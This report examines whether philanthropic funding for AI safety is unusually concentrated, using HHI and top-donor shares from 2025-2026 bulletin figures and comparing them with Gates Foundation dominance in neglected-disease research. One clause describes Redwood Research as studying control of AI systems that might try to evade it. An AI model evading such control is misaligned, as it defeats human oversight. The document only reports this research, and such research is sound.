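# Is AI safety funding unusually concentrated? A comparison with other fields that depend on philanthropy

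## What donor concentration means and how it is measured

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Foundations and wealthy individuals fund part of this work, as do governments and AI companies. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal for new donors, describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" but gives no percentage. Whether the share is unusual depends on what one counts and which other fields one compares it with.

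In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna explained that the money pays for tests of what AI systems can do, for technical and policy safeguards, and for training people to work in the field. People worry that a single dominant donor could withdraw suddenly, steer what researchers study, and pass its own blind spots on to everyone it funds. Coefficient Giving itself provided an example of a blind spot when it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller independent fund had already acted. Stan (2026) addressed the risk of withdrawal in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' stock-market value.

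### Three measures on an invented field

Suppose a field has four donors, who give $60 million, $20 million, $15 million and $5 million a year. The total is $100 million, so their shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%.

The top-donor share is the percentage of all the money counted that comes from the largest donor, here 60 percent. The top-two share adds the second-largest donor, which brings it to 80 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every donor's percentage share.

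60² + 20² + 15² + 5² = 3,600 + 400 + 225 + 25 = 4,250

The index runs from near 0, for a field of many small donors, to 10,000, for a field with only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same value. An index of 4,250 gives about 2.4, so this field of four donors is roughly as concentrated as a field of two or three equal ones. According to Macheel (2024), two economists arrived at the index separately. Albert Hirschman used a version of it on trade patterns in 1945, and Orris Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in 1950. Competition authorities now use it on companies' market shares, but the same calculation works for donations.

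Each measure has a gap, and small changes to the invented field bring it out.

| Gifts in $ million | Top-donor share | Top-two share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 15, 5 | 60% | 80% | 4,250 |
| 60, 15, 5, and twenty gifts of 1 | 60% | 75% | 3,870 |
| 40, 40, 15, 5 | 40% | 80% | 3,450 |
| 46, 46, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 46% | 92% | 4,250 |

If twenty donors giving $1 million each replaced the $20 million donor, grantees would have many more places to apply, but the top-donor share would stay at 60 percent because it counts only the largest donor's giving. If instead the largest of the original four donors gave $20 million less and the second-largest gave $20 million more, the field would no longer have a dominant donor, yet the top-two share would still be 80 percent.

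The HHI can hide how much a field depends on its largest donor. A field with two donors at 46 percent and four very small ones can have an HHI of exactly 4,250, the same as the original field, where the largest donor gives 60 percent and the next largest 20. But a group rejected by one of the 46 percent donors can apply to another of equal size, and the original field has no second donor as large as the first. The HHI is therefore of limited use for the question here unless the top donor's share is reported with it.

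The HHI is also harder to calculate, because it requires every donor's share and public records often name only the large donors. We can still set bounds on it from incomplete figures. If we know only that the largest donor gives 60 percent, the HHI must lie between about 3,600 (if the rest comes from many tiny donors) and 5,200 (if the rest comes from one donor, which adds 40², or 1,600).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as "moderately concentrated" and those above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". On that scale, a single donor providing 43 percent of a field's funding makes the field highly concentrated regardless of how the rest is divided, because 43² is already 1,849 (our calculation). Regulators use these thresholds to screen company mergers, and have changed them over time. Macheel notes that the 2010 U.S.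 guidelines presumed harm only above 2,500, and that the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800. The economic theory behind the index is also about sellers. If companies sell identical goods and compete over how much to produce, a higher HHI goes with higher profit margins. Donors don't sell goods or earn margins, so a score above 1,800 doesn't mean that a philanthropic field has failed a test designed for philanthropy.

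Two further problems affect all three measures. One is that a figure for a whole field can misstate how concentrated its parts are. The OECD gives the example of an industry with ten separate markets, each with its own monopolist. The three largest companies together have only 30 percent of the industry, and if the markets are of equal size, the HHI is only 1,000 (our calculation: 10 × 10²). Similarly, several branches of a research field could each depend on a single donor while the field as a whole looked fairly mixed. A field-wide figure can also overstate how much some groups depend on the largest donor. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. Such groups may have no access to the field's largest source of money.

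The formulas also treat donors as independent, though their fortunes may rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large AI safety donor, depend on AI for much of their wealth. If the $60 million and $20 million donors in the invented field held the same stocks, one crash would put 80 percent of the money at risk, but the HHI before the crash would still be 4,250.

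### What goes into the total

So far, we have counted only the philanthropists in the invented field. The field also has a government agency that gives $50 million a year in grants to outside researchers, and a company laboratory that spends $50 million on its own safety staff. The largest donor still gives $60 million, but its share depends on which of three totals it is measured against.

| Basis | What it counts | Total | Largest donor's share |
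|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Foundations and private donors only | $100 million | 60% |
| External-funding | All money that passes to another organisation | $150 million | 40% |
| All-sources | Philanthropy, government and company money together | $200 million | 30% |

The largest donor's share is half as large on the all-sources basis as on the philanthropic one, and the HHI drops from 4,250 to about 2,313. But independent groups can still apply only to the same four donors and the same agency, because the laboratory's $50 million pays its own staff. Including that money is what lowers the largest donor's share from 40 percent of external funding to 30 percent of all funding. If the agency also spent its budget on its own staff, the donor's share of external funding would return to 60 percent, while its all-sources share would stay at 30 percent.

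No single basis is correct for every purpose. The external-funding basis most closely reflects the choice facing a university group or small non-profit looking for its next grant. The all-sources basis is a better guide to how much of a field's work would continue if the largest donor left, since the laboratory would go on paying its staff. The philanthropic basis fits Coefficient Giving's claim, which was about philanthropy. Shares for different fields are comparable only if they are measured on the same basis.

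Mistakes are easy to make because funding trackers (regular surveys of who pays for a field) have their own conventions. The most detailed is G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on research into neglected diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. Policy Cures Research's *G FINDER 2024 Introduction* (2025) describes separate analyses of public, philanthropic and private funders, so a philanthropic share can be calculated. However, the survey reports companies only as an anonymous total, so the HHI across all sources can be bounded but not calculated exactly. Its standard totals also include what organisations spend on their own research, as Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* explains, so this self-funding must be subtracted to get a figure for external funding.

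### Donors, grantmakers and regranting

A donor owns the money, and a grantmaker decides where it goes. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), so outsiders could reasonably treat the two as one. This is less true now. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), Coefficient Giving's giving across all causes in 2025 was over $1 billion, with over $200 million of that from donors other than Good Ventures. Moskovitz also gives to AI safety through other grantmakers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Manifund, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*).

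Coefficient Giving's share as a grantmaker is therefore different from Moskovitz and Tuna's share as donors, and the two shares are relevant to different risks. The risk of sudden withdrawal depends mostly on the donors, whose fortune may shrink or whose interests may change. Blind spots come mostly from the grantmaker, because the same staff judge proposals regardless of whose money it is. Coefficient also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. They make their own decisions, but on advice from the same people, so counting only Coefficient's own grants understates its influence.

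In regranting, one grantmaker gives money to another, which then grants it out again. A list of funders that includes both will count the same dollars twice. Manifund, which runs a platform for small grants, warns that its list has some of these overlaps, such as Coefficient's donations to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

In the invented field, suppose that $10 million of the $15 million donor's budget came from the largest donor. Then only $90 million of new money entered the field, and the largest donor supplied $60 million of it, so its true share is 67 percent, not 60. If each grant is instead credited to whoever chose the final recipient, the largest donor's share is $50 million out of $90 million, or 56 percent.

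G-FINDER offers both views, which Policy Cures Research calls direct and indirect funding. Direct funding includes payments to intermediaries, such as the non-profit partnerships that develop medicines with little commercial market, but excludes what the intermediaries pay onward. Indirect funding includes those onward payments and excludes the payments to intermediaries. Some intermediaries report few or none of their onward payments, so the indirect totals are too low. The direct view is better for showing who supplies a field's money.

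### Three meanings of "unusually concentrated"

"Unusually concentrated" can mean that one donor's share is higher than in similar fields. The result depends heavily on which fields one picks. Almost any field would look concentrated next to one with thousands of small donors and a large government budget. Neglected-disease research, where the Gates Foundation dominates philanthropy, is an obvious comparison because its funding is well recorded.

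Someone may instead mean that the share exceeds a limit that a person or institution has set. Such limits often apply to one organisation's budget rather than a whole field. For example, many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. A donor's share of a field is the average of its shares in the grantees' budgets, weighted by budget size. If one donor supplies 60 percent of everything the grantees receive, they cannot all keep its share below half, and if some do, others must depend on it for more than 60 percent.

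The third possible meaning is that funding is concentrated enough to do harm, which cannot be determined from any index. Even in antitrust, where the HHI has been used for decades, Macheel stresses that it is not enough by itself and that judges also consider other evidence. Antitrust does have studies linking the index to outcomes, and Macheel cites work by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman on American retail mergers between 2006 and 2017. Mergers that raised the HHI by more than 200 points led to price increases 5.1 percentage points larger than those that raised it by less than 100. For philanthropy, the equivalent evidence would show what happened to projects, staff and research priorities when a dominant funder reduced or redirected its funding.

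A field can easily be too concentrated in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose most fields comparable to the invented one have a donor who gives between 55 and 70 percent of the funding. The invented field's 60 percent is then ordinary, but it is still too high for every grantee to get no more than half its money from any one source. The harm depends on things the percentages leave out, such as how much notice the donor gives before leaving, what reserves the grantees hold, and whether the $20 million donor could and would step in. A donor who gives 60 percent and winds down over five years may well do less damage than one who gives 25 percent and stops overnight.

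## The AI safety figures for 2025 and 2026

AI safety has no equivalent of the survey that the G-FINDER team runs every year, under a fixed definition, for neglected diseases. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund published in the summer of 2026 and has revised several times since. Manifund wrote it largely for grant seekers, and many of its entries are best guesses from public information. Where a funder works in several fields, Manifund tries to count only its AI safety funding. The bulletin covers foundations, donor advisers and pooled funds, so the shares below are on the philanthropic basis, which excludes safety spending by AI companies and governments.

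### The share in 2025

In the summer edition, Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own, comes next with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, has $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, has $30 million. Two funders have $10 million each: Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund for urgent gaps. The smallest entries are Manifund's own platform, with $6 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants, with $3 million.

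Our calculation from these figures, in $ million, runs as follows.

Total: 400 + 60 + 35 + 30 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 = 554

Top-donor share: 400 ÷ 554 = 72%

Top-two share: (400 + 60) ÷ 554 = 83%

HHI: 72.2² + 10.8² + 6.3² + 5.4² + 1.8² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.5² ≈ 5,400

An HHI of 5,400 corresponds to fewer than two equal-sized donors. Almost all of the index comes from Coefficient, whose squared share is about 5,200. If a single donor had given the other $154 million, the HHI would still have been only about 6,000. The HHI therefore adds little to the top donor's share, and the result depends on whether the $400 million for Coefficient and the $554 million total are right.

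Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026 has slightly different numbers for the same year: $409 million for Coefficient, $15 million for AISTOF and $1.2 million for the LTFF. The total rises to $566 million, but the top-donor share stays at 72 percent, the top-two share at 83 percent and the HHI at about 5,400 (our calculation).

Before the bulletin, people quoted rougher estimates. In December 2024, Benjamin Todd, who had just helped SFF choose its grants, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money, he wrote, often got 80 percent of their funding from it. His figures are for a donor, whereas the bulletin's 72 percent is for a grantmaker.

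### How far the 72 percent could be off

The table below starts from the November edition and makes one change at a time. All the shares are our calculations.

| Change to the 2025 figures | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 72% |
| Leave out Coefficient's general fund for catastrophic risks | 67% |
| Keep that fund, and use Coefficient's own higher total for its AI work | 73% |
| Count only the AI part of SFF's grants | 73% |
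| Add funders known to be missing | 69% |
| Double every other funder's figure | 57% |
| Halve every other funder's figure | 84% |
| Count only Good Ventures' money, if it supplied four-fifths of Coefficient's AI grants | 58% |

Manifund gets the $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the GCR Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Any grants in the second list that are unrelated to AI make Coefficient's share look too high.

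Unpublished grants have the opposite effect. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). That is about $27 million more than the total of the first list. The public lists also change long after the year ends. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

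Coefficient's lists record a grant in full in the year it is made, even if the money has to last several years. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years. Coefficient's AI commitments more than doubled that year, from $168 million to $351 million, so what its grantees could spend in 2025 was probably well below what it committed. Counting commitments as spending therefore overstates Coefficient's share of the year's spending, unless the other funders' figures contain as many long grants.

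The other rows are less reliable than Coefficient's. Longview's $60 million comes from a post by a team member, who wrote that it had directed "over" that amount. Longview later reported over $75 million, but that figure covers all its causes. Outsiders can trace little of this money. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a fund that paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Most of the rest went through recommendations to individual donors.

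AISTOF publishes no annual totals. Manifund based its first estimate on the $30 million that the fund had raised over three years. Manifund's newer figure comes from Trace, its database of AI safety grants, which has itemised only 9 percent of the money it attributes to AISTOF. Manifund describes Trace's totals for funders that don't report as best guesses.

SFF's figure is better documented but slightly too large, because not all of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025 was for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 recipients by the work they do and finds that about 86 percent of the money went to AI. Excluding the rest lowers the field's total by $5 million and raises Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

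None of these errors alone could bring Coefficient's share below half. Even if Manifund had missed half the giving of every other funder on its list, Coefficient would still have supplied 57 percent of the total.

Double counting has little effect on the 2025 figures. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so that sum may appear in both rows. Because BlueDot made almost no grants until 2026, Coefficient's large gift to it appears only once.

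The difference between donors and grantmakers matters more. By Berger's figures, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's giving across all causes in 2025. If they also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, about $327 million of the $409 million, or 58 percent of the field's funding, came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But that fifth is an average across a dozen causes, and the share for AI is not public. Longview also has several donors, so splitting its $60 million among them would reduce the top-two share and the HHI.

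### Money that nobody has counted

Some funders are missing from the 2025 column. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year, but Manifund has no figure for its 2025 giving. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, made eight grants worth $7.1 million. General foundations give less. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records a 2025 grant of $300,000 for meetings where leading scientists discuss AI risks. Together these three funders' giving comes to about $27 million.

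How much missing money would it take to change the picture? To bring a funder's share down to a given level, divide its giving by that share and subtract the total already counted. For the summer edition's 2025 figures (our calculation, in $ million):

To reach 50%: 400 ÷ 0.5 − 554 = 246

To reach one third: 400 × 3 − 554 = 646

All of this money would have to come from funders other than Coefficient. On the November figures, the two sums are $252 million and $661 million. The $27 million from the three missing funders is about a ninth of the $252 million needed to bring Coefficient's share down to half.

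The bulletin has rows for only 13 funders, while Trace covers more than 800, with grants going back to 2007. There could be many more that nobody has listed, but a long list of small funders doesn't necessarily add up to much money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million from one of its funds in six months. At that rate, it would take more than a hundred funders to supply $246 million in a year.

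A few large private donors could make up the difference more easily. The best hint that they exist is a 2025 estimate by Coefficient Giving. It put philanthropic funding to limit climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI in 2024, which leaves $282 million to $582 million from other donors. In the bulletin, other donors gave only about $157 million in 2025. If they gave $282 million to $582 million in 2025 as well, Coefficient's share that year was between 41 and 59 percent (our calculation).

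This estimate is hard to reconcile with Todd's. If Good Ventures provided more than half of the money in 2024, and Coefficient's commitments were $168 million, the whole field received less than about $336 million. The minimum in the climate comparison is $450 million.

The comparison deserves less weight than the bulletin because Coefficient rounded the ratio and did not list the donors it counted. The $168 million may also leave out some of its policy grants, which would make the amount left over for others too large. Still, Coefficient can see private gifts from the donors it advises, and Manifund cannot, so a few hundred million dollars in unlisted giving is a serious possibility.

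However, grantees' difficulty raising money elsewhere suggests that other donors do not yet give as much as Coefficient. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that groups Coefficient rates highly can still be short of funds, partly because they are trying to find other donors and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer. This is an insider's impression, as Luke Muehlhauser runs a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient.

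The evidence supports a share of about two-thirds to three-quarters of traceable philanthropic money. The share of all philanthropic money could be closer to half.

### Expectations for 2026

The bulletin also has a column for what each funder expects to give in 2026. That column changed a good deal between the summer and November.

| Expected in 2026, $ million | Summer edition | November edition |
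|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 20 | 45 |
| AISTOF | no figure | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 |
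| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF and its successor | no figure | 4 |
| **Total** | **1,780** | **1,852** |
| Top-donor share | 56% | 54% |
| Top-two share | 76% | 67% |
| HHI | about 3,800 | about 3,300 |

We calculated the totals, shares and indices. For the summer edition, the index is 56.2² + 19.7² + 14.0² + 5.6² plus about 6 points from the smaller funders.

By either edition's figures, the field would be clearly less concentrated in 2026 than in 2025. The November HHI is equivalent to about three equal donors, compared with fewer than two in 2025. Coefficient's expected giving is about two and a half times its 2025 figure, but the other funders' total is growing faster, from a smaller base of $157 million to $852 million. Part of that growth is only apparent, because funders such as Astralis were active in 2025 but have no figure for that year.

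Longview's entry shows how uncertain these numbers are. In the spring, its website listed a running total of $89 million in AI grants through the end of 2025, and by June the total was $266 million. Manifund doubled the difference to estimate $350 million for the year. It then found a recruitment page that gave Longview's goal as moving $200 million, and used that number instead. Longview has since taken the recruitment page down. If the earlier estimate was right, Coefficient's share would be 50 percent rather than 54.

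The $1 billion figure for Coefficient comes from Muehlhauser, who expected about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from the dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises. In March, Berger had warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because its teams might prioritize longer-term growth. By September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion and had committed $352 million in August alone.

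### What funders had announced by the autumn

The record for 2026 is thinner than the forecasts. By November, Coefficient's two public lists contained 88 grants worth $287 million, less than it says it committed in August. Manifund found three large grants that the lists leave out:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far
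- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up

With these included, the documented total is at least $527 million (our calculation).

Comparing that sum with what other funders expect to give over the whole year would understate Coefficient's share, at 38 percent, because the sum leaves out half of Coefficient's own forecast.

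Of the other large funders, SFF has the clearest record. In its main 2026 round, it recommended $63.1 million for 114 organisations, more than the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. The round was the first with a second funder. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.0 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund grants together. That round should distribute around $45 million, but by November Lightcone had not published a total or a list of recipients.

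If Good Ventures supplies $1 billion through Coefficient, adding Moskovitz's $34 million through SFF and Lightcone brings his and Tuna's share to about 56 percent (our calculation), slightly more than Coefficient's 54 percent as a grantmaker. In 2025, the donors' share was probably smaller than Coefficient's. SFF offers applicants an alternative grantmaker to Coefficient, but almost half of its money comes from the same fortune.

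### The new donors

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in initial grants, awarded that December to 208 community organisations across the United States. The foundation has since promised at least $1 billion over a year for several programmes, including ones on medical research and the effects of AI on jobs.

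The foundation's money for AI safety belongs to a programme called AI resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, introduced the programme in 2026. It covers the safety of AI models, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme. By November, it had not published a list of them, so Manifund's $250 million is an estimate. We calculate that Coefficient's share for 2026 would rise to 58 percent if the foundation granted only $130 million this year, and to 62 percent if the foundation were left out.

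Astralis is smaller but more useful to groups that want independent money. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and none of its well over a dozen donors is dominant. By August, it had raised more than $60 million for 2026 and was aiming for $100 million. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. The chipmaker NVIDIA has also pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain, but Manifund leaves this pledge out of its totals.

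In July, Manifund's author observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. Growing public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Astralis and Beckers weaken that observation only a little, because Beckers's foundation has also supported AI safety groups since 2023.

The bulletin does not include the sums that could change the field most. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to set aside 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation (our calculation), for an Anthropic Public Benefit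 Fund.

Those are promises of shares, so their value changes with the share price. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the founders' pledge at about $30 billion less, using the price from the last private sale. It also pointed out that the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its own filing. Employees can have their gifts matched by up to three to one, but the value of this money also depends on the share price, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) stressed.

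Little of this money can arrive in 2026. Pollard noted that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that non-profits in global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. But on the November forecasts, another $148 million from other funders, little more than a thousandth of the founders' pledge, would reduce Coefficient's 2026 share to half, and $1,148 million would reduce it to one third (our calculation).

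New donors would not necessarily reduce Coefficient's influence over funding decisions. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and people expect it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had basically no idea how much would come, since the donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a new funding platform, also predicts that Coefficient, Longview and SFF will receive much of the incoming money. In that case, Good Ventures could provide a much smaller share of the field's funding while the same staff at Coefficient still chose where most of the money goes.

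## Neglected-disease research and the G-FINDER survey

Neglected diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, mostly affect people too poor to make new medicines profitable, so research on them relies on governments and foundations. In 2023, the Gates Foundation provided 83 percent of the field's philanthropic funding, a larger share than Coefficient's 72 percent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. But the Gates Foundation provided only about 19 percent of neglected-disease funding from all sources, because the US government gave two and a half times as much.

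These figures are more reliable than any for AI safety because the G-FINDER team has surveyed the field every year since 2007. The seventeenth annual report, *Smart Decisions* (2025), from Impact Global Health (formerly Policy Cures Research), covers the 2023 financial year. The 2023 figures below come from it unless another source is named.

### What counts as neglected-disease research

Impact Global Health sets the survey's scope with an expert advisory committee and a three-stage filter. The disease must fall disproportionately on people in low- and middle-income countries, there must be a need for new products against it, and the market must be too weak for companies to develop them on their own. The filter applies to types of product as well as to diseases. The survey counts only research on diagnostic tests for leptospirosis, for example, and only research on vaccines for rheumatic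 fever.

Under the market test, the G-FINDER team stopped counting dengue vaccine research after 2012, because the vaccines had become commercially attractive as dengue spread, including to several rich countries. The team still counts research on dengue drugs, although companies now spend heavily on those too. Excluding products that companies want to develop removes company money from the total, so governments and foundations account for a larger share of funding in G-FINDER than they would in a survey of all research on the same diseases. The test has less effect on Gates's share of philanthropic funding, because that figure excludes companies anyway.

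The survey covers everything from basic research to follow-up studies of approved products. It leaves out health services, advocacy, routine disease surveillance, public education and general capacity building. Most of the Gates Foundation's giving falls outside the survey. According to Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*, the foundation awarded $5.4 billion in grants in 2024, about seven times the $775 million it gave to neglected-disease research in 2023. The 83 percent covers only research philanthropy, not money for mosquito nets or vaccination campaigns.

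Manifund has no such agreed definition to work from, and its AI safety totals include policy work and training, which correspond to the advocacy and capacity building that G-FINDER leaves out. A definition as strict as G-FINDER's would exclude Coefficient's $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, for instance, but also some of the other funders' grants, so Coefficient's share could be higher or lower than 72 percent.

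Organisations that have tracked research funding for years can still disagree widely about the size of a field. Stop TB Partnership's *2024 TB Research Funding Trends Report Launched* (2024) announced the results of a separate survey, which found that tuberculosis research received $1.2 billion in 2023, or 24 percent of a $5 billion target. The survey's total is about 50 percent higher than G-FINDER's total of $806 million for the same disease and year.

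### How the team collects and adjusts the figures

Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* explains that the survey goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries. These include research institutes, intermediaries and companies as well as funders, which helps the team follow money from one organisation to the next. Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026), which republishes the data, notes that large funders usually reply and that the team gives priority to chasing those that don't. Any gaps are therefore likely to be among smaller funders, whose absence has little effect on the funding shares. In AI safety, by contrast, Manifund is most likely to miss private individuals, some of whom may give a great deal.

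G-FINDER counts only money that has reached the recipient, whereas Coefficient's public lists record a grant in full in the year it is made. For example, the Gates Foundation has committed $844 million to the Gates Medical Research Institute, its own affiliate for developing medicines and vaccines, but had paid out only about $133 million well over a year into the grant. If G-FINDER recorded grants as Coefficient does, this grant alone would have exceeded the foundation's total payments for neglected-disease research in 2023.

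The survey leaves out gifts in kind, which are hard to value. The team converts every amount to US dollars and adjusts for inflation. Funding rose by a little under 4 percent from 2022 to 2023 before the inflation adjustment, but fell slightly after it. The adjustment matters for trends in the amounts, but has almost no effect on shares within a single year because it scales all the donors' figures by roughly the same factor.

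The total can also grow simply because more organisations answer the survey. The team therefore publishes "participation-adjusted" figures, which compare only the organisations that reported in both years. In 2023, reported spending by small drug and biotechnology companies rose 22 percent, to $78 million, because of new respondents. Companies that had also answered the year before accounted for only $28 million of that, a fall of nearly half from 2022. Across the whole field, funding fell by $29 million before the adjustment and by $70 million after it.

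The AI safety figures need the same treatment because Manifund's November list has 2026 forecasts for the Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund but no 2025 figures for either. Leaving both out of the 2026 total raises Coefficient's expected share from 54 to 57 percent (1,000 ÷ 1,742, our calculation).

The G-FINDER team pools the companies' anonymous figures into two totals, one for multinationals and one for small firms. AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't report the cost to any common survey, so AI safety lacks even a pooled total.

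### Who pays for the survey

The Gates Foundation is the dominant philanthropic funder in the field, and it has funded G-FINDER, the survey that measures this dominance, since the survey began. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for the 2023 figures through core funding for Impact Global Health. It also appears in the survey as a small funder of neglected-disease research.

Gates has a stake in the results of the work it sponsors, but there is little sign that it has discouraged awkward findings. In its tenth report, which the foundation paid for, the team warned against relying on a single foundation. *Smart Decisions* describes the foundation's largest vaccine project as a gamble and discusses whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Grant recipients also fill in the survey, so the team has a second source on where Gates's money goes.

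A more serious worry is that the survey could end. The Gates Foundation, which sponsors it, plans to close by 2045. Without another sponsor, the field could lose its best record of neglected-disease funding just when it most needs to know who is replacing Gates.

### The 2023 figures

Funders spent $4,170 million on neglected-disease research in 2023. Governments and public international bodies provided $2,622 million of this, foundations and other philanthropic donors $929 million, and companies $619 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was by far the largest funder. We calculated the shares in the table.

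| Funder | $ million | Share of philanthropy | Share of all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,827 | | 44% |
| Other public funders | 795 | | 19% |
| Gates Foundation | 775 | 83% | 19% |
| Wellcome | 109 | 12% | 3% |
| Other philanthropic donors | 45 | 5% | 1% |
| Companies | 619 | | 15% |

Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, is the only other large philanthropic donor. Its funding fell by $4.9 million, or 4.3 percent, which implies a 2023 figure of about $109 million. The third-largest, Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, gave about $13 million. On the philanthropic basis, the HHI is therefore (our calculation):

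83.4² + 11.7² + 1.4² ≈ 6,960 + 138 + 2 = 7,100

All the remaining donors together add fewer than 5 points. An HHI of 7,100 is equivalent to about 1.4 equal donors, and the top two donors gave 95 percent of the money. By all three measures, neglected-disease philanthropy in 2023 was more concentrated than AI safety philanthropy was in 2025. A research group that Gates turned down could try Wellcome, but the other donors together gave $45 million to the entire field.

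When government and company funding is included, the NIH is the largest donor, with 43.8 percent of the total, followed by Gates with 18.6 percent. The companies are anonymous, so an exact HHI can't be calculated, but the named funders account for most of it. The NIH adds 1,920 points (43.8²) and Gates 345 (18.6²). The other governments, agencies and foundations together add only about 30 to 70 points, because each is much smaller. The largest of them, the European Commission, gave $177 million in 2022, according to Statista's *Leading organizations in funding for research and development on neglected diseases*.

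That leaves the companies' $619 million. This spending would add almost nothing to the measured concentration if it were spread thinly across many firms, and would add the most if one multinational had spent all of the multinationals' $541 million and one small firm all of the small firms' $78 million.

13.0² + 1.9² ≈ 172

We therefore calculate that the all-sources HHI is between about 2,300 and 2,500. The range is narrow because companies, whose funding is reported anonymously, supply only 15 percent of the money. If they supplied half, the range would be so wide that the index would be nearly useless.

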